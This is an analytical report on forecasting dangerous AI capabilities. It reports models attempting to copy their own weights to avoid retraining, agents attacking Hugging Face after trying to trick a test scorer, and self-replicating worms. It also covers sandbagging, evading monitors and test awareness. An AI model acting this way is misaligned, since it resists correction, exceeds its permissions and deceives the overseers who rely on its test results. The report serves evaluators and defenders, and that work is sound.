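Outside experts mostly accepted the result but questioned its importance. O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that malware has copied itself between machines for decades and that the researchers had planted the weaknesses in this experiment. Jeff Watkins, a consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the experiment closer to an automated intrusion than to a new form of machine life.

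A more specific objection is that models are large. The weights that Opus copied come to about 119 gigabytes, and moving them within an hour means sending more than a quarter of a gigabit every second. This should look very suspicious on a monitored company network. Watkins thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos would need too many computing resources to replicate feasibly.

Air and colleagues largely accept the criticism that their targets were weak. The targets had a single simple flaw and none of the protective layers that real systems often have. They reply that AI is getting better at breaking into systems anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the 81 percent figure can't be used as an estimate of the chance of success against a real target.

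They accept that defenders could in principle detect the copying, but doubt that defenders would react in time. The organisations with suitable hardware are those that run AI models, where large transfers are routine. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a 2024 industry report found that the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. That figure covers all kinds of intrusion, many much harder to notice than this one, so it probably overstates the delay. The experiment had no defenders, so neither side has tested its claim.

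The disagreement about who would use autonomous replication is smaller than it seemed from the headlines. Watkins worries more about criminals using AI agents than about models escaping on their own, and Air and colleagues also discuss deliberate release by people as one of two main threats. Air and colleagues add that a rogue model would face extra obstacles, such as getting hold of its own weights.

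Palisade also published an online simulator of how such agents might spread. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it extrapolates what would happen if agents were as effective in the real world as in the tests. The critics dispute that assumption, so the simulator can't help settle the argument.

### A larger network in June

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a much longer test with more machines. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built one around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a known type of weakness, and left it alone for seven days each time.

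On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The weaker infected machines relied on models running on those with suitable processors, so there were fewer independent AI systems than infections.

Exploiting a weakness was the bottleneck. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives success rates of about 80 percent for finding a weakness, 53 percent for exploiting it and 88 percent for copying, so a single attempt would complete all three steps about 37 percent of the time. The worm could reach 62 percent of the network because it had a week to keep trying. With two independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 60 percent of the time.

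In Palisade's tests of Opus 4, by contrast, copying had been the main obstacle and getting in had been easy. The order probably reversed mainly because Guan and colleagues gave the worm ready-made tools for copying and used more varied targets. People who write the software around a model can remove the difficulty of one stage, and then a ranking of stages based on testing the model alone no longer applies.

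The study also challenges researchers' earlier view that small models were not a serious replication threat, which was based on evaluations where the models made basic errors and lost track of long tasks. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models mostly lacked information and could make good enough decisions if the surrounding software supplied it. Their results support this, but they did not publish the software, so outsiders can't easily check how much the results depended on it.

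### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Both of these experiments needed powerful graphics processors, which relatively few machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across cheap household devices instead. They reported in October that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

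Anthropic ran two main experiments. In one, it split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). In the other, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

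So one model could run on the cheap machines, and a different, larger one could spread. Each part of the problem has a solution, but no model has yet combined them. This is a good example of why passing component tests doesn't prove that a model can do the whole task.

The criticism resembled the response to Palisade. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the agents had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login, so the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Anthropic itself had acknowledged the missing login and called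 the results an upper bound.

Kurtzer is right that nobody has demonstrated replication on such devices. But Zhou and Freeman were mainly forecasting that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast is unusually easy to check because it has a date and a standard. Even if it proves correct, it would not mean that small models could spread across devices that require a login, because it leaves out the stage that Anthropic removed.

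The timing of GLM-5.2's success fits AISI's December 2025 estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so an open-weight model should have reached a similar level between June and October. GLM-5.2 had done something comparable by October, although the tests differ too much to say that it had caught up with Opus.

When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. Each generation could learn from the last, so the copies' chances of success were not independent. This suggests that testing a single copy could underestimate how well later copies perform.

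### Survival and unprompted replication

In 2025, models did worst at two stages, starting a copy and keeping copies running. The best models can now readily start a copy on an undefended machine, but there has been no comparable test of keeping copies running. Palisade's longest chain lasted less than three hours. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week, but they deliberately gave it no means of concealment, and their results don't show how long it would last against people trying to remove it.

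Survival determines whether replication grows or dies out. If each copy makes n attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy leaves n × p successors on average, and the number of copies grows only if n × p is greater than 1. At Opus 4's success rate, a copy would need more than 18 attempts. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33 percent, it would need four, which would take two to four hours at Palisade's pace. At 81 percent, two would be enough. Higher success rates therefore leave defenders much less time, but a quick response can still stop the spread.

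These numbers hold only if there is always another suitable machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with graphics processors is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They gave their agents the target's address, so they did not test this search. Guan and colleagues' worm found its own targets, but on a small network where every machine had a weakness. Anthropic's work on household devices is relevant because a model that could run on them would have far more potential targets.

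None of these three experiments tests whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. AISI had seen no model do so spontaneously by December 2025, though models have tried to copy themselves in tests designed to provoke such attempts. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been instructed to do so, but Wijk and colleagues traced their behaviour to an attempt to trick a test's scorer.

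AI companies have meanwhile reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 to a checkpoint for further assessment, and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. This is easier to defend for closed models, because a model that can't reach its own weights can't copy itself, however skilled it is at the later stages. Open-weight models lack that protection, and Palisade's and Toronto's worms both ran on them.

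## Signs that a stage is about to fall

Hints that a breakthrough was coming are easy to find in hindsight. A hint is useful as a warning only if it is also rare when no breakthrough follows and reaches evaluators and defenders early enough for them to act. Several of the best signs became public only after the change they could have predicted.

### Occasional success before reliable success

A model that completes a stage once in twenty attempts already has the necessary abilities and mainly lacks consistency. Newer models are usually more consistent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), separated three kinds of progress: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, and solving them with fewer tokens. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, newer models improved in all three ways. Reliability improved on all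 but one of the six sets of tasks in this analysis, a medical one.

In Palisade Research's replication experiment, Claude models also went from rare to frequent success within nine months. But Palisade published the results for the older and newer models together in 2026, so the earlier result gave no advance warning.

Low success rates are easy to dismiss because progress looks smaller near zero. If the odds of success double with each new model, the success rate goes from 2 percent to 4, 8, 14, 25, 40 and then 57 percent, so the first doubling adds 2 percentage points and the last adds 17.

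Small tests often miss this phase. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one success. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as newly solved only if at least two of five attempts succeeded. This rule excludes lucky one-off results, which is sensible for comparing models, but a model with a 5 percent success rate would meet it only about 2 percent of the time. For early warning, evaluators need to run more attempts and should report single successes.

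Occasional success doesn't always become reliable. OpenAI's models stayed near 50 percent on Irregular's evasion challenges from April 2025 to September 2026. Reliable success can also appear without visible warning, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

### Scores that rise with the token budget

If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, some of its failures are due to the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more computation could get further with the same model, and a more efficient successor might get as far within the old limit.

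McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the capture-the-flag challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones, a cyber range. All ten models that attempted the challenges were still improving when they reached the limit, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. Those three came out between November 2025 and March 2026, so the sign appeared before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April.

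However, it is almost always present. The researchers measured the remaining growth as

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and called it weak if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 71 challenges and five attempts at each, two late successes in 355 attempts are enough to exceed that line. On The Last Ones, one additional step in one of five runs is enough. Even o3, from April 2025, was still improving on the challenges, so an evaluator who treated this as an alarm would have been on alert for a year before any model finished the range.

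A flat curve is also ambiguous. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off probably because it could go no further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

How much a larger token budget helps is more informative than whether it helps at all. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the larger budget added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when a model can search, check its work and revise it. Models in their cyber tests received feedback on whether they had succeeded. An intruder usually gets such feedback when breaking into a machine, but not when trying to stay unnoticed. In a wet lab, feedback comes from experiments that may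 take days, and a larger token budget doesn't speed them up.

The study's strongest practical lesson is to compare models at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets. Newer models often gain more from large budgets, so a test with a low limit can understate progress more and more over time.

### Full marks on component tests

When a model scores nearly perfectly on tests of separate skills, whatever still stops it from completing the whole task must lie elsewhere, perhaps in linking the skills or in conditions the tests leave out. Such scores are therefore a sign that the bottleneck has moved, but not necessarily that the whole task is about to become possible.

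In cybersecurity, benchmark saturation was a sign several months before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company had considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin's agents had the benefit of extra training and human expertise, and the company sells the kind of testing that would replace these benchmarks, but its account fits the rapid rise in Irregular's scores during the same months.

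Models can reach the maximum score on a component test even when the stage is not about to fall, because the test may not measure the component that matters. In biology, models were already outscoring specialists on troubleshooting tests in 2024, yet a year later Active Site's trial found no detectable increase in the share of novices who completed the core laboratory sequence.

A perfect score may also reflect answers in the training data. After Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned about memorisation and reported building a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its lead. But a saturated test can't measure further improvement, so evaluators lose a source of warnings as models get stronger.

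### Gains between checkpoints of one model

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If the model improves a lot between two checkpoints, an assessment of the earlier one may be out of date before release. In principle, this sign gives the earliest warning, because the developer can see the gain before customers have the model.

The best published example of a capability gain preceding a breakthrough is Mythos Preview. Its newer checkpoint finished an AISI range that the earlier one had not, and seven months later other models solved Zero Energy. This is only one case, and the later models came from OpenAI rather than Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how often such a gain precedes a breakthrough.

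The gain between checkpoints was not much use to outsiders as a sign, because AISI published the newer results in May, about a month after Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version. Late training can also concentrate on skills that resemble the test, and the gain may then not carry over to other stages. A developer could make this sign much more useful by testing both checkpoints under identical conditions, with more than ten attempts each, and publishing the comparison before release.

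### Shorter doubling times

A shorter doubling time for AI time horizons brings every date forecast from the trend closer, and METR's estimate has fallen by about half. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months, for 2019 to 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave about four months for software since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

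Most of the acceleration was public by July 2025, nine months before a model finished The Last Ones. At the end of 2025, AISI's published estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks was still "at most eight months". METR's recent software trend was the better public warning of the coming progress in cybersecurity.

The further change in doubling time, from four months to 3.6, is small. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent each time, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would move a predicted date by about four months.

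Equal multiples of a time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore double nearly four times in that range with little real improvement. This might exaggerate earlier acceleration, but it can't explain growth after mid-2025, when software horizons were already around 100 minutes.

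A single new model is a poor guide to whether the trend has changed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a software horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, close to Cotra's original prediction. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the forecast no longer looks clearly too low.

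### Applying the software trend to physical work

Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR, put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, and said that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Getting from two minutes to eight hours would take nearly eight doublings, or more than two years at the software rate, but nobody has shown that horizons for physical work grow at that rate.

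Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Judgement seems to lag even in work done on computers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

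AI's performance on real office work may also lag behind its benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores with horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' internal horizons. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, which would put a predicted date 18 months too early at the current rate. This is a serious objection to using the trend for messy work, but it does not invalidate AISI's direct measurements of intrusion tasks.

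For a laboratory stage, the trend is at most evidence about the advice a person might receive. Faster software progress could still change the bottleneck by improving the equipment that does the physical work, but that equipment would have to be tested separately.

### Growing use in real incidents

Attackers test AI under conditions that evaluators often leave out, including initial access and active defenders. They can also be ahead of evaluators in building software around a model. In the September 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work at several stages, about seven months before a model completed AISI's first range. Someone watching only the range scores would have thought linking the stages was still a major obstacle.

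Recorded use of AI in attacks is a sign that defenders see only after somebody has suffered one. Incident records are incomplete, so the sign can arrive late, and recorded use can grow simply because detection has improved. Changes in what attackers ask AI to do are more useful than the total number of cases. In Anthropic's data on banned accounts, use shifted slightly from preparing tools towards live operations before the more automated cases of 2026.

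Developers can also turn an incident into a test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built simulated tasks in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The tests measured what the models tend to do, so Astra's result is not evidence that it was unable to attack.

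In biology, waiting for this sign would be indefensible. Serious attempts are so rare that the first clear signal might be the harm itself.

### Which way past forecasts were wrong

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most people who forecast AI progress underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for developments that company leaders expected in six would have done fairly well.

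Todd's forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. McFadyen and colleagues had found that later models generally kept gaining from larger budgets on this benchmark after older ones levelled off. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's stricter 80 percent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

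The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need new ideas. A similar gap seemed likely between following a planted route through a network and finding an unplanned one, but the Astra models found unplanned routes too.

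Todd blames the habits of averaging the older, slower trend with the faster one that began in 2024 and of reading benchmark scores on a linear scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent looks trivial.

These errors don't justify moving every date earlier, because some other forecasts expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a change they expected in 12 months would take 16. Forecasters also expected far more novices to succeed in Active Site's trial than did. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on overall employment and economic output so far. The case for earlier dates is strongest for stages that a model can do alone on a computer.

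The same acceleration caused most of the misses, so they aren't independent, and eighteen months of forecasts may amount to one large lesson rather than dozens of small ones. Todd had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, so a forecaster who has already adopted the faster trend should be careful about also correcting for past pessimism.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

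A capability threshold is partly a prediction that the ability it describes will matter and that the company's tests will detect it in time to strengthen safeguards. The clearest example of a model reaching the top level involves OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The table shows how much notice each public step gave before Astra's release.

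| Date | Step | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI first publishes its Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds | More than two and a half years |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High, one level below Critical | About seven months |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 27 days |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical | 2 days |
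| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | – |

The framework described what defenders should worry about long in advance, and the High rating was a sign that Critical might come next, but neither included a date. The first specific warning came 27 days before release. OpenAI could hardly have announced its conclusion sooner, because it had reached it only the night before the warning, after tests over the previous few days. But it could have published an earlier forecast giving the probability that its next model would reach the threshold.

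Four weeks helped OpenAI more than defenders. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The released version of Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A large organisation would struggle to find and update its vulnerable systems in four weeks. Defenders got some extra time because OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

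A defender who waited for a "Critical" rating would have waited too long. In July, before the August warning, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High, took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, although a more capable research model did most of the work.

OpenAI confirmed the August statement's prediction about Astra within 25 days, and AISI's Zero Energy results later gave it partial outside support. The public evidence for the rating is still narrower than the definition. The definition's first condition requires many critical systems, but OpenAI's September statement describes attacks on only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system.

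When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, proof that the model has it does not always follow. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The next month it applied that rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, since certainty may come too late. But outsiders can't count such a decision as confirmation of a forecast, and they should ask developers to say whether tests have shown that a model crossed a threshold or the company is only treating it as crossed.

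### The interval before open-weight models catch up

A developer can restrict access to a closed model, monitor how people use it and ban accounts. Once an open-weight model reaches the same ability, people can use it without those controls. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. In December 2025 it estimated from outside data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

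GLM-5.2's replication result in October 2026 roughly fit AISI's range. Counting from 7 April, when Anthropic's partners received the stronger Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would appear between August and December 2026. The same calculation for Astra gives January to May 2027.

These dates assume that the gap in overall performance applies to a particular stage. Open-weight developers may catch up sooner in programming than in evasion, for instance, and a gap measured between released models leaves out stronger ones that a company keeps to itself. The starting date also matters, because if a company tests a model privately for three months and publishes nothing until release, defenders lose three months of preparation.

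When AI progresses faster, the same lag in months can mean a larger difference in ability. If time horizons double every seven months, a model six months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, its horizon is less than a third as long. Defenders still mostly need calendar time, because faster AI progress doesn't reduce the work of replacing old systems.

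The buffer may end before an open-weight model arrives. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. In biology, this took 10 minutes of expert work on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Better safeguards can therefore preserve more of the buffer, but defenders shouldn't count on having all of it.

### Hidden underperformance and test awareness

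Most of these signs depend on models performing as well as they can in tests rather than deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can complete a stage 60 percent of the time but recognises nine out of ten attempts as tests and fails those on purpose. Its measured success rate would be 6 percent, and a test with ten attempts would more likely than not record no successes. Evaluators would mistake the stage for a hard bottleneck, and the model's ability would seem to appear suddenly after release.

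AISI confirmed that models could underperform when told to, but by December 2025 it had not detected a model doing so unprompted during its tests. That finding is a year old and covers weaker models than today's. Deliberate underperformance is also harder to detect on difficult tasks, partly because capable models make genuine mistakes on them, which are hard for monitors to distinguish from deliberate ones.

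OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could underperform without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stressed that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra otherwise broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The findings are therefore evidence that Astra could hide a warning sign, but they don't show that it has.

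Test awareness can make results misleading even if a model never underperforms. A model that recognises a simulated opportunity to attack may decline it because it is a test, which would look the same as good behaviour. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face incident is encouraging, but the record alone can't show whether Astra held back because it recognised the tests.

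Success at a stage is more reliable evidence of what a model can do than failure, provided that the evaluator has checked for cheating, because a model can fail a stage it is able to complete. Such failures pose the greatest risk when safety decisions require a high score before any action. The risk is smaller under a standard of "cannot rule out", as long as the people applying it don't treat a low score as enough to rule the ability out.
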